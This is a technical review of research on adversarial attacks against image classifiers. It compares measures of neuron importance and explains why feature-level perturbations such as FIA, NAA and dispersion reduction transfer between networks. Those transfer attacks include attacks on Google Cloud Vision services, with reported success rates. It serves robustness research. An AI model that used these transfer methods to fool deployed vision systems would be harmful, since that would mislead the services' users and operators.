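If large activations cause a network's mistakes, the neurons that fire most strongly should also be the ones that its answer depends on. According to *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018), papers that discuss a hidden neuron's importance tend to use its activation as a proxy, either alone or multiplied by a gradient. But a ReLU's output is never negative, even when it lowers a prediction's score, so the activation alone doesn't show whether the neuron makes that prediction more or less likely.

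### Firing strength, change and influence

Three quantities need to be kept apart:

- Firing strength is the neuron's activation on a given input.
- Change under attack is the difference between its activations on the clean and attacked versions of that input.
- Influence is how much the network's answer depends on such a change.

Papers use "neuron sensitivity" both for change under attack and for influence.

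Suppose a network chooses between "cat" and "dog", and its last hidden layer has two neurons. Neuron A fires strongly and has a small weight on the cat score, while neuron B fires weakly and has a large weight on the dog score.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on the clean image | 10 | 0.5 |
| Activation on the attacked image | 8 | 1.1 |
| Change under attack | −2 | +0.6 |
| Outgoing weight | 0.2 (to cat) | 2 (to dog) |
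| Effect on the cat score's lead | −0.4 | −1.2 |

Cat leads dog by 2 to 1 on the clean image, but dog leads by 2.2 to 1.6 on the attacked image. Neuron A fires 20 times as strongly as B on the clean image, and its activation changes more than three times as much under the attack, but B accounts for three quarters of the change in the gap between the cat and dog scores. B's activation also more than doubles, so B might count as over-activated relative to its clean level while still firing far less than A.

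A deeper problem with comparing raw activations between neurons is that their scale is partly arbitrary. Multiplying B's incoming weights and bias by 20 and dividing its outgoing weight by 20, to 0.1, leaves the class scores unchanged for every possible input. Yet B now fires at 10 on the clean image, as strongly as A, and at 22 on the attacked one, a change six times as large as A's. Weight decay and batch normalisation restrict such rescaling during training, but some of the difference in firing strength between two neurons may still be only a difference in scale. Multiplying the activation by the outgoing weight removes the problem, as does dividing the change by the neuron's usual activation.

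Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, use activation times weight because a highly activated neuron may contribute little if its outgoing weight is tiny. They examined images of planes that an attack had caused a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 to classify as cars. Neuron 476, which responds to the wheels of planes, stopped firing, and neuron 214, which responds to the wheels of cars, began to fire in response to the plane's wheels.

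Even activation times weight can stay nearly the same when a neuron responds to a different part of the image, because the activation is averaged over the whole image. When an attack changed the classification of an image from cat to dog, neuron 403 had nearly the same value before and after, but it responded to the cat's face in the clean image and to its feet in the attacked one.

The outgoing weight isn't a reliable guide by itself either. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) compared the size of neurons' weights with a game-theoretic measure of how much each neuron contributed to performance. The correlation was weak in networks with only as many neurons as the task needed, and it rose with the number of neurons. When training penalised the sum of the absolute weights, the correlation was high at every network size.

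### How much a neuron changes

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, measure change under attack. (This is a different Zhang from the one behind Cosine-UAP.) They call each channel a neuron, and for channel m of layer l they define

σ = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖F(xᵢ) − F(xᵢ′)‖₁ / d

where F(xᵢ) is the channel's grid of activations on clean image i, F(xᵢ′) is its grid on the attacked version, d is the number of positions in the grid and N is the number of images. The notation ‖·‖₁ means the sum of absolute values. If a channel with four positions goes from 1, 0, 2, 1 to 3, 0, 1, 1, the absolute changes are 2, 0, 1 and 0, so σ = 0.75, although the channel's mean rises by only 0.25. The measure would therefore catch neuron 403. It doesn't distinguish between a channel that an attack excites and one that it silences.

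To find out whether the channels that change most also matter most, Zhang and colleagues compared σ with a measure of contribution. For an attacked image that the network assigns to target class y, the contribution of neuron m in the last hidden layer is

φ = F(x′) · W(m, y)

where W(m, y) is the weight from the neuron to the score for y. The 20 neurons with the highest contributions to each image receive between 20 and 1 votes, and the totals over all images rank the neurons for that class. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between σ and contribution averaged 0.428 and ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 across the ten target classes. With ResNet-18 on 200 ImageNet classes, it was above 0.40 for more than half of them.

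A correlation of 0.428 is moderate, since one ranking accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the other. Some of the correlation arises because neurons that are silent on both the clean and the attacked image have no change and no contribution, which puts them at the bottom of both rankings. The contribution also includes what a neuron would have added to the target's score without the attack, so a neuron could rank as important even if the attack barely affected it.

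Zhang and colleagues also compared the top 20 neurons in the two rankings, using a similarity score based on the number of edits needed to turn one list into the other. The score averaged 0.554 on CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 1. This average is hard to interpret because the printed formula gives 0.5 for two lists of 20 with no neurons in common. Some reported values are below 0.5, so their code probably used another version of the formula.

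A suppression test by Zhang and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They multiplied the outputs of the 10% most sensitive neurons in VGG-16 by a coefficient β, then did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen insensitive neurons. Scaling down the sensitive neurons made accuracy on clean images collapse by the time β reached about 0.7, while scaling down the others hardly changed it, so the neurons that attacks disturb most are also neurons the network needs. At β = 0.95, the two networks were about equally accurate on clean images, and the one with the sensitive neurons scaled down resisted attacks better. At lower values of β, its loss of accuracy soon outweighed the gain in robustness.

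However, σ depends on a neuron's scale, and a weakly firing neuron's activation can't drop far. The sensitive group may simply have contained the stronger neurons, in which case a 30% cut would have removed much more activation from it than from the comparison group. Matching the groups by firing strength would make the comparison fairer.

For comparisons between layers, Zhang and colleagues divide the change by the clean activation:

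σ_ratio = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖F(xᵢ) − F(xᵢ′)‖₁ / ‖F(xᵢ)‖₁

In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, this ratio was 1.88 before the ReLU and 15.83 after it, under a projected gradient descent attack with a limit of 8/255. They conclude that ReLUs amplify the error, but a ReLU can't increase the difference between two values. The ratio probably rises because the ReLU shrinks the denominator. Suppose a channel has pre-activations of −2 and 0.1 at two positions, and an attack raises both by 1. Before the ReLU, the total change is 2 and the ratio is 2/2.1, or about 0.95. After the ReLU, the activations go from 0 and 0.1 to 0 and 1.1. The total change halves to 1, but the denominator falls from 2.1 to 0.1, so the ratio rises to 10.

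After a ReLU, a channel's activations can't fall by more than their clean total, so falls can add at most 1 to the ratio, and a value of 15.83 must come mostly from rises. So attacks on single images make some quiet channels fire much more than they did on the clean image, though a few nearly silent channels could dominate the average. A large rise isn't necessarily over-activation, since it may still be within the channel's normal range for other images.

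### How far a neuron must move to change the answer

Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, measure influence instead, and they do it without reference to any particular attack. For neuron i and input x, they define Δ(i, x) as the smallest change to the neuron's output that makes the network misclassify x. A small Δ means a sensitive neuron. For the last hidden layer, there is a simple formula:

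Δ(i, x) = (l_y − l_r) / (W(i, r) − W(i, y))

Here l_y is the score of the correct class y, l_r is the score of a rival class r, and W(i, ·) is the neuron's weight to each class. The numerator is the correct class's lead over the rival, and the denominator is how much that lead shrinks per unit change in activation. In the cat-and-dog example, the lead is 1. To erase it, neuron A would have to fall by 1/0.2 = 5 and neuron B rise by 1/2 = 0.5, so B is ten times as sensitive.

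The lead is the same for every neuron, so for a given pair of classes the ranking depends only on the outgoing weights, not on how strongly a neuron fires. A strongly firing neuron could have a low Δ, but only if training happened to give it a large difference between its outgoing weights. Raw Δ also depends on scale. After the rescaling described earlier, B would have to rise by 10, and A would appear more sensitive than B.

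Suri and Evans then built an attack around one neuron at a time:

1. Choose the neuron with the smallest Δ for the image.
2. Calculate the class scores the network would produce if that neuron's output changed by Δ and all the others stayed the same.
3. Search for a slightly altered image that gives scores as close as possible to these.

An attack on k neurons repeats this separately for each of the k most sensitive neurons and counts as a success if any attempt works. The table compares its success rates with those of projected gradient descent, which attacks the whole network with 20 restarts of 100 steps each. The perturbation limit is 8/255 for the CIFAR-10 networks (VGG-19) and 4/255 for the ImageNet networks (ResNet50).

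| Network | Projected gradient descent | 1 neuron | 4 neurons | 16 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 99.9% | 34.1% | 74.9% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 50.7% | 15.7% | 33.2% | 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10, trained to raise Δ | 49.5% | 27.4% | 56.9% | 66.9% |
| ImageNet, standard | 99.9% | 98.1% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 62.3% | 31.9% | 44.4% | 48.6% |

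A single neuron is enough to guide a successful attack on 98.1% of images for the standard ImageNet network, but the attack may not work through that neuron. The attack's objective contains only the class scores. On CIFAR-10, VGG-19 computes ten scores from the 512 neurons in its last hidden layer, so many combinations of activations give the same scores. The chosen neuron determines the goal of the search, but the altered image may reach it by changing the activations of hundreds of other neurons. To show that the attack worked through the chosen neuron, Suri and Evans would have to measure its activation on the altered images.

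Attack success depends on Δ to some extent. In the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, targeting neurons with a higher Δ succeeded less often up to about the 400th of the 512 neurons, with no clear pattern after that. The remaining neurons hardly vary across the dataset, so no real image is likely to move them by the required amount, yet the search found successful perturbations when targeting the corresponding scores. This is another sign that the attack doesn't have to move the neuron it targets.

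Suri and Evans originally hoped to make networks more robust by removing sensitive neurons. Removing the most sensitive 20% lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3. Removing nearly half of the neurons, starting with the least sensitive, had almost no effect. These results agree with the suppression test of Zhang and colleagues, even though Suri and Evans ranked neurons by influence and Zhang and colleagues ranked them by change.

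Suri and Evans then trained a network to avoid relying heavily on any one neuron. It kept an accuracy of 92.9% on clean images, and under projected gradient descent it looked slightly more robust than the adversarially trained network. But the 16-neuron attack succeeded 66.9% of the time, 17 points more than projected gradient descent, which is supposed to be the stronger attack. When a narrower attack does better, the broader one has probably failed to find useful gradients, so some of the apparent robustness is likely to be gradient masking. They also report that perturbations computed on a standard network often fooled this one, which also suggests masking.

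### Swapping feature maps

A correlation doesn't show which changes cause an error and which merely accompany it. In the cat-and-dog example, both neurons change whenever the attack succeeds. If we change only A to its attacked value in the clean network, cat still leads by 1.6 to 1. If we change only B, dog leads by 2.2 to 2, so B's change is enough to cause the error and A's isn't.

Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, applied this idea to the first convolutional layer of three networks. They ran the clean and attacked images through that layer, replaced some of the clean channels with the attacked ones, and passed the mixture through the rest of the network. They used only images that the network classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Interpretability researchers call this kind of technique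 activation patching, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as copying part of an intermediate layer's activity into or from a corrupted run.

The clearest results came from a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, which had 16 channels in its first layer and was attacked with a strong automated version of projected gradient descent at a limit of 8/255. Swapping one channel lowered accuracy by up to 19 percentage points, and swapping three lowered it by up to 98, though most of the 560 possible sets of three had little effect. In an EfficientNetV2 trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, swapping certain sets of four channels out of 32 lowered accuracy by more than 50 points. A small network that separates handwritten 3s from 7s was harder to disrupt, and only sets of about seven of its 16 channels had serious effects.

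If the effects were additive, three channels that each lower accuracy by at most 19 points would lower it by at most 57 together, well short of the 98-point drop. One reason they aren't additive is that accuracy changes only when the predicted label does. One swap can remove most of the correct class's lead without changing the label, and the next swap then changes it. A ranking of single neurons, whether by σ, Δ or firing strength, would not show these combined effects.

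Coppola and Lee repeated the experiment on the ResNet-20 with two other kinds of attack, Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump. These caused comparable losses of accuracy only when nearly all the channels were swapped. But the same combinations of channels had the largest effects on the class scores under all three attacks. Which channels are vulnerable thus seems to depend mainly on the network, while the attack determines how concentrated the damage is.

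This is stronger evidence of cause than a correlation, but mixing clean and attacked channels may create a state that no real image produces, and the later layers could respond to it in unusual ways. The swap also carries over everything the attack did to a channel, including rises, falls and changes of position, so it can't show that a rise in firing was responsible. Testing that would require keeping the channel's attacked pattern and returning only its overall strength to the clean level.

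A few channels may also be enough to cause an error without being necessary to the attack. One could test whether they are necessary by restoring them to their clean values in an otherwise attacked image and checking whether the correct label returns. With 16 channels, restoring three is the same as swapping the other 13, so Coppola and Lee's swapping method can answer this question, but they concentrate on small sets of swapped channels.

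The study comes closest to measuring firing strength in its analysis of filter weights. Channels with larger filters (by Euclidean norm) tended to be more vulnerable, and Coppola and Lee suggest that larger weights enlarge the perturbation. Larger weights also enlarge the response to the clean image, so these may well be the channels that fire strongly. But a standard ResNet-20 has batch normalisation straight after its first layer, which cancels the scale of each filter. The analysis also plots each of the 16 channels once for every number of channels swapped, which makes the correlation look better supported than it is.

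In a network's later layers, the channels that an attack changes most aren't necessarily the best ones to target. *NAT* (Nakka and Alahi, 2025) examined an existing attack designed to disturb a whole layer of VGG-16. The attack left about 424 of the layer's 512 channels largely unaffected, and the eight it disturbed most all responded to similar circular textures. When Nakka and Alahi trained separate attacks on individual channels, the most successful one targeted a different channel and did better than the other single-channel attacks on 23 of 41 networks.

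The influential neurons can also change during an attack. In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) ranked the neurons of a 12-layer vision transformer by activation times gradient, an estimate of influence, on 500 pairs of clean and attacked images. In the first three layers, few of the top 2% of neurons on attacked images were missing from the top 2% on clean images. In the late layers, the missing share peaked at 60–70% before dropping sharply at the end. A large turnover is expected because their attack tries to give an image the internal representation of a different one. Still, a ranking made on clean images can miss most of the neurons that are influential under attack.

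### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training greatly reduces how much neurons change under attack. Zhang and colleagues trained one VGG-16 normally on CIFAR-10 and another adversarially. The adversarially trained network was less accurate on clean images (85.1% against 91.1%), but at a perturbation limit of 8 it classified 37.2% of attacked images correctly, compared with 0.1% for the normally trained one. The table shows the relative change, σ_ratio, in the last convolutional layer.

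| Perturbation limit (out of 255) | Before ReLU, standard | Before ReLU, adversarially trained | After ReLU, standard | After ReLU, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.11 | 7.36 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1.48 | 0.23 | 11.11 | 1.78 |
| 8 | 1.88 | 0.66 | 15.83 | 8.24 |

The reduction is nearly tenfold at the smallest limit and much smaller at the largest. Steadier neurons may not cause the robustness, since any training that keeps the answer steady would probably make the layers before it steadier too.

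Zhang and colleagues partly tested this by adding a penalty on neuron changes to adversarial training. Accuracy under a ten-step attack was 37.4% without the penalty, 39.6% when it covered the 10% most sensitive neurons, 37.9% when it covered all neurons, and 35.5% when it covered a random 10%. The choice of neurons therefore affects accuracy, but the gains are small.

For influence, by contrast, Suri and Evans found that, after scaling, Δ had a similar distribution in standard and adversarially trained VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10, with many low values in both. Together, the two studies suggest that adversarial training mostly makes neurons harder to move, and doesn't much increase the distance they have to move before the answer changes. This reading is tentative because the studies used different networks and Suri and Evans measured only the last hidden layer.

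Suri and Evans report that adversarial training also sets more activations to zero than ordinary training does. Less firing in a more robust network fits the over-activation account, but counting silent neurons doesn't show whether the remaining ones fire more or less strongly under attack.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to rank neurons by firing strength and compare that ranking directly with change under attack or with influence. The correlation of 0.428 comes closest, but its measure of contribution multiplies activation by the outgoing weight, so it can't separate the effect of activation from that of the weight. Even the relationship between weights and importance has had little attention, according to *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026).

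Existing methods would make one part of the comparison easy. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) measures a neuron's effect by setting its activation to zero and recording how the network's loss and accuracy change. It then sorts the inputs by how strongly they activate the neuron and calculates how much of the total effect comes from the highest-ranked inputs. If firing strength made no difference, the top 10% of inputs would account for 10% of the effect. Applying the same calculation to attacked images would show whether a neuron matters more when an attack makes it fire more strongly. Comparing different neurons would also require putting their activations on a common scale, for instance with z-scores, because otherwise their ranking could change without any change in the network's behaviour.

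## Why perturbations aimed at activations transfer between networks

A neuron's influence is specific to its network. An attacker with access only to a surrogate network can disturb its influential neurons, but the attack will transfer only if the same change to the image also disturbs something the target network depends on.

### Fitting the surrogate too closely

An attack on the final label can use any feature that changes the surrogate's prediction, including features that no other network has learned. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) describe this as overfitting in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*. They argue that a classifier learns any signal that improves its accuracy, so each network learns some "noisy" features of its own as well as features of the objects in the image.

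Suppose the correct class's lead depends on 3s + 4p in the surrogate and on 3s + 4q in the target. Both networks use feature s, but only the surrogate uses p and only the target uses q. The lead is 2 in both networks, and the attacker can move the surrogate's features by a total distance of 1.

| Attack | Change in s | Change in p | Lead in surrogate | Lead in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
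| On the surrogate's label | −0.6 | −0.8 | −3 | 0.2 |
| On the shared feature | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The label attack does the most damage to the surrogate, but the target still answers correctly. The attack on the shared feature fools both.

An attack whose objective is set in a hidden layer may fit the surrogate less closely because the objective doesn't depend on how the surrogate's last layers turn features into a label. But a hidden layer also contains features specific to the surrogate, so an attack that disturbs the whole layer still uses part of its perturbation budget on them.

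Wang and colleagues' comparison attacks include MIM, which raises the loss on the label and averages gradients over successive steps, and NRDM, which ignores the label and maximises the distance between a layer's activations on the clean and attacked images. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, MIM fooled Inception-v3 on every image but fooled six other ImageNet classifiers only 36.7% of the time on average. NRDM fooled Inception-v3 less often (90.2%) and the others more often (43.9%), as the overfitting argument predicts. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, however, NRDM fooled the other networks less often than MIM did (74.2% against 84.4%). Moving the objective to a hidden layer therefore doesn't reliably improve transfer, and the attacker also has to choose how to change that layer's activations.

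### Lowering the spread of a feature map

Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, start from the observation that objects become hard to recognise in a photograph with very low contrast. Their attack lowers the "contrast" of a hidden layer instead. For an image x, it searches for the x′ that minimises

Std(f_k(x′)), with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 16

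where f_k(x′) is the list of activations in layer k and Std is their standard deviation. The objective uses no label. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019), the search would reach its optimum when every activation in the layer had the same value.

Lu and colleagues justify the attack with a simplified network in which the score of the correct class c is a weighted sum of the activations, y_c = w_c · a. A small step of size α that lowers the standard deviation changes this score by

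Δy_c = −α · Cov(w_c, a)/Std(a)

The published formula has different constants but the same sign. The covariance is positive when the strongest activations are multiplied by the largest weights, which is usually why the network chose class c, so the score for c falls. But a rival class's score can fall as well. In the next table, the correct class's score depends only on the first of four activations, and the rival's depends only on the second.

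| | Activations | Standard deviation | Norm | Correct class's score | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8, 2, 1, 1 | 2.9 | 8.4 | 8 | 2 |
| Halfway | 5.5, 2.5, 2, 2 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Completely flat | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 6.0 | 3 | 3 |

Flattening removes the correct class's lead but doesn't reverse it. In this simplified setting, the argument better explains how a network loses evidence than how it reaches a particular wrong answer. In many tasks, losing evidence is enough to cause an error. An object detector, for instance, misses an object when no score reaches the detection threshold.

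That may be why dispersion reduction transfers well to other tasks. Lu and colleagues computed perturbations on three ImageNet classifiers and tested them on five object detectors, using photographs from two collections. They measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how well a detector finds and labels objects. Dispersion reduction lowered it to an average of 12.8, compared with 16.7 for the best of the other attacks. But the 16.7 averages a weak and a strong setting of that attack. The results in their table average 14.7 for the strong setting alone, which uses 100 steps, as dispersion reduction does. On segmentation networks, they report a mean overlap of 20.0 for dispersion reduction against 25.9, and the gap shrinks to about three points when only the strong setting is counted.

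They also attacked four commercial services from Google, using 100 images for each. The table shows how the services performed on images perturbed with VGG-16 as the surrogate. Each service's answers on the clean images count as correct, so the baseline is 100 in every row.

| Google Cloud Vision service | Momentum attack on the label | Same attack with random resizing | Dispersion reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
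| Image labels (accuracy) | 41% | 39% | 23% |
| Explicit content (accuracy) | 62% | 57% | 35% |
| Object detection (mean average precision) | 42.6 | 36.5 | 32.9 |
| Text (words recognised) | 15.9% | 16.1% | 4.1% |

The two attacks on the label ran for only 20 steps here. In the detector tests, they became much stronger with more and larger steps, so these margins probably overstate the advantage of dispersion reduction. Even so, the perturbations transferred from a network that labels photographs to systems that read text, whose internals Lu and colleagues could not access.

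### Attacking the features that support the label

Wang and colleagues' own method, the feature importance-aware attack (FIA), decides separately for each activation whether to raise or lower it:

1. Make many copies of the image and delete random pixels from each.
2. For each copy, compute how much the true label's score would change per unit change in each activation of layer k.
3. Add up these gradients over the copies and scale the result to a norm of 1. Call it Δ.
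4. Change the image to minimise Σ Δᵢ · aᵢ(x′), where aᵢ(x′) is activation i on the changed image.

The search lowers an activation with Δ = 0.5, because it supports the label, and raises one with Δ = −0.3. An activation with Δ close to zero hardly affects the objective, even if the activation is large. Deleting pixels changes fine detail but preserves the object's overall shape and texture. Wang and colleagues therefore expect the averaging to preserve gradients for the object and cancel gradients for features specific to the surrogate.

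Their comparison includes FDA, an earlier attack by Ganeshan and colleagues. At each position in the layer, FDA lowers activations above the average across channels and raises those below it. It therefore uses firing strength as a sign that a feature supports the label, while FIA uses an estimate of the feature's influence. The table averages the published results for four surrogates, with attacks from each tested on six other networks.

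| Attack | Effect sought in the hidden layer | Success on the surrogate | Success on the other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | None (raises the loss on the label) | 99.8% | 58.1% |
| NRDM | Any change | 89.0% | 61.3% |
| FDA | Lower strong activations, raise weak ones | 87.7% | 57.7% |
| FIA | Lower activations that support the label, raise those that oppose it | 96.7% | 82.8% |

FIA's lead of 25 points over FDA suggests that influence predicts what transfers much better than firing strength does. But FIA also averages over altered copies of the image, which may reduce overfitting by itself. Wang and colleagues tested a version of MIM that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step. It averaged 69.6% on the other networks, 11.5 points above plain MIM and 13 points below FIA, so random alteration probably accounts for some of FIA's lead.

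The neuron attribution-based attack (NAA), from *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (2022), estimates importance differently. A gradient gives the effect of a tiny change in an activation, but not how much the activation already contributes. NAA multiplies a neuron's activation relative to a baseline by its "integrated attention", which accumulates gradients along a path instead of taking one at the original image. The product is the neuron's attribution, Aᵢ. It is positive if the neuron supports the output and negative if it opposes it. The attack then minimises

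Σ f_p(Aᵢ) over positive attributions − γ · Σ f_n(−Aᵢ) over negative attributions

The functions f_p and f_n control whether a large attribution counts for more than several small ones, and γ sets how much negative attributions count. For example, three neurons might have attributions of 6, 1 and −2. If f_p and f_n leave their inputs unchanged and γ = 1, the objective is the plain sum, 7 − 2 = 5. With γ = 0 it is 7, and strengthening neurons that oppose the label doesn't change it. The paper reports that a weighted objective works better in practice than the plain sum.

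### Does the perturbation have to raise activations?

Dispersion reduction transfers even though its objective is almost the opposite of over-activation. In the four-activation example, it lowers the strongest activation and the layer's norm, both of which GD-UAP is designed to raise. A perturbation can therefore transfer without an objective that rewards strong activations. However, flattening a middle layer could still cause unusually high activations in later layers. Lu and colleagues report that later layers change a great deal, but they don't report whether the activations there rise.

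How well an attack on a hidden layer transfers seems to depend less on the size of the disturbance than on whether it removes evidence for the correct answer or adds evidence against it. NRDM maximizes the disruption and has a 61.3% success rate on other networks, only three percentage points higher than an attack on the label. FIA disturbs the layer selectively and succeeds 82.8% of the time.

In their standard form, FIA and NAA each reward both rises and falls in activations, so neither separates the two effects. Splitting FIA's objective in two would separate them. One version would lower only the activations with positive Δ, and the other would raise only those with negative Δ, using the same surrogate, layer and perturbation limit.

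Dispersion reduction, FIA and NAA compute a new perturbation for each image and can work with the features already in it, so comparisons with universal methods such as GD-UAP and TRM-UAP are of limited use here.

### Similar filters and similar directions of high gain

One possible reason for transfer is that networks trained on photographs learn similar filters in their early layers, for edges, colours and simple textures. Lu and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis for why their perturbations work across tasks, but they don't compare the filters of different networks. TRM-UAP's focus on shallow layers is based on the same idea.

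Results by layer only partly support the idea that perturbations transfer because different networks have similar layers. Attacking the middle layers of VGG-16 did more damage to other networks than attacking the earliest or latest ones. The researchers' explanation is that the limit on perturbation size leaves little room to reduce the spread of activations in the first layers, while the spread near the output is already small. The best layer to attack may therefore depend as much on how far a perturbation can change its activations as on how closely it resembles a layer in the target network.

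Perturbations may also transfer because different networks amplify changes along the same input directions. This can happen even if the neurons in one network don't correspond to those in the other. For example, if one network's first layer has weight matrix W and the other's has QW, where Q is a rotation, then ‖QWv‖ = ‖Wv‖ for every input direction v, because rotations preserve length. Both layers therefore amplify a change along v by the same factor.

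High gain alone isn't enough, though. The singular-vector experiments produced their best perturbations from the layer with the smallest singular value, and a large disturbance can miss the features that decide the label. A proper test of this explanation would compare the leading singular vectors of several networks on the same images and check whether network pairs with better-aligned vectors also show higher transfer.

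### Features in superposition

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, offer an explanation based on how networks store information. A feature in their account is a direction in a layer's activation space, not a single neuron. If a layer has more features than dimensions, their directions can't all be perpendicular, so activating one also changes the values that later layers read for others. This arrangement is called superposition, and the unwanted changes are called interference. If feature j has activation aⱼ and direction vⱼ, with length 1, later layers read

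aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over every other feature i

On ordinary inputs, most features are inactive and the second term stays small. An attacker can increase it by slightly activating many features. If 20 features each rise by 0.1, and each overlaps with the target feature by 0.2, the reading for the target feature rises by 0.4 without any direct evidence for it. Small changes add up in the same way to raise a single neuron's pre-activation. This accumulation is a specific reason why unrelated features might contribute to a wrong answer.

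Stevinson and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial task. Each class has one or more inputs. Most inputs are zero and the rest are between 0 and 1, and the correct label is the class whose inputs have the largest sum. A linear encoder compresses the inputs to m numbers, and a linear decoder turns these into scores for k classes. When m is smaller than k, the network has to use superposition, yet it still classifies more than 95% of clean inputs correctly. Unusually, the task allows the true label to be recalculated after an attack, so an attack counts only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one.

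For a perturbation of fixed Euclidean length, the best way to raise class t relative to class s is

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

where W_e is the encoder's weight matrix, and w_t and w_s are the decoder's weights for the two classes. The attack changes each input in proportion to how far that input's direction lies along the line from s to t. Projected gradient descent found almost the same perturbations. Their cosine similarity with the formula was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with zero for random directions.

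The number of dimensions doesn't determine which attacks work. In an example from the paper, two networks each place three classes in a plane. Classes 1 and 2 have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) in both networks, but class 3 has direction (1, 1)/√2 in network A and (1, −1)/√2 in network B. The best attack on A for turning class 1 into class 2 leaves the input for class 3 unchanged, while the best attack on B changes it more than the input for class 1 or class 2. B's attack, when applied to A, has 71% of the effect of A's own best attack of the same length.

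To connect this with transfer, Stevinson and colleagues changed which inputs tended to be active together in the training data. Features that are often active together interfere with each other most, so training tends to arrange them with little overlap. The similarity column compares the angles between class directions in independently trained networks with six classes and two dimensions.

| Relationship between inputs in the training data | Similarity of arrangements | Transfer rate |
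|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Active in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| All classes linked in a cycle | 0.92 | 98% |

The increase from 5% to 98% is striking, and the experiment controls the supposed cause directly. But superposition isn't all that changes, because as the arrangements become more alike, the networks also become more alike as functions. Stevinson and colleagues prove that rotating all the encoder and decoder directions together leaves the best attack unchanged. Such a rotation also leaves every class score unchanged, so any input perturbation would transfer between the two networks. The more useful part of their account is the explanation that independently trained networks might end up with the same weaknesses because the data favour one arrangement.

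They also tested whether superposition causes the vulnerability. When networks had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any perturbation size they tried. In networks with two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight.

Tests on image classifiers gave less decisive results. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, ResNet-50 and MLP-Mixer networks with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they estimated how much the perturbation pushed the image towards each class other than the original and target, then compared these estimates with predictions based on the overlaps between class directions. For vision transformers on CIFAR-10, the correlation between estimates and predictions was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. For ResNet-50, it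 fell from 0.80 to 0.33.

Some of this correlation comes from the design. In a network with two dimensions before the class scores, two numbers determine all ten scores, so an attack that moves an image from one class towards another has to affect the other scores in a fairly predictable way. The correlation can also be high in networks without an added narrow layer. When stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions these networks' representations used from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

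A larger problem for the account is that reducing superposition didn't make the image classifiers noticeably harder to attack. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 2/255, accuracy under attack was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten, even though the average overlap between classes fell from about 0.6 to 0.12. Because accuracy on clean images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, the wider networks kept a smaller share of their correct answers under attack. Stevinson and colleagues take these figures as evidence that vulnerability isn't just due to low capacity. The figures also suggest that interference between classes isn't the main source of vulnerability in these networks, which is compatible with their claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

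The arrangement of classes was similar across training runs, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99. This similarity would help attacks transfer if interference determines which perturbations work, but the correlations don't measure transfer itself. The similarity disappeared when Stevinson and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained on millions of ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was close to 100%, and the classes were evenly spaced in an order that differed randomly between runs. If the interference account is right, attacks that depend on this arrangement should transfer poorly between such networks.

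### Perturbing hidden layers directly

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) added perturbations directly to hidden activations instead of to the image. These perturbations mostly failed to transfer between networks, which seems to contradict the idea that networks share internal features.

Their mathematical argument uses two networks that give identical outputs. The first computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its hidden representation of the input x and w is a list of output weights. The second uses the transformed representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, so the transformation cancels:

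(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

Any change to the input has the same effect on both networks. But adding a vector d to the hidden representation changes the first network's output by w · d and the second's by w · Qd, which generally differ.

In the simplest case, two networks have the same two hidden neurons in opposite order, and each network's output depends only on the neuron that detects stripes. This neuron comes first in network A and second in network B. An attacker who adds 5 to the first neuron's activation in each network changes only A's output, but one who adds stripes to the image changes both outputs.

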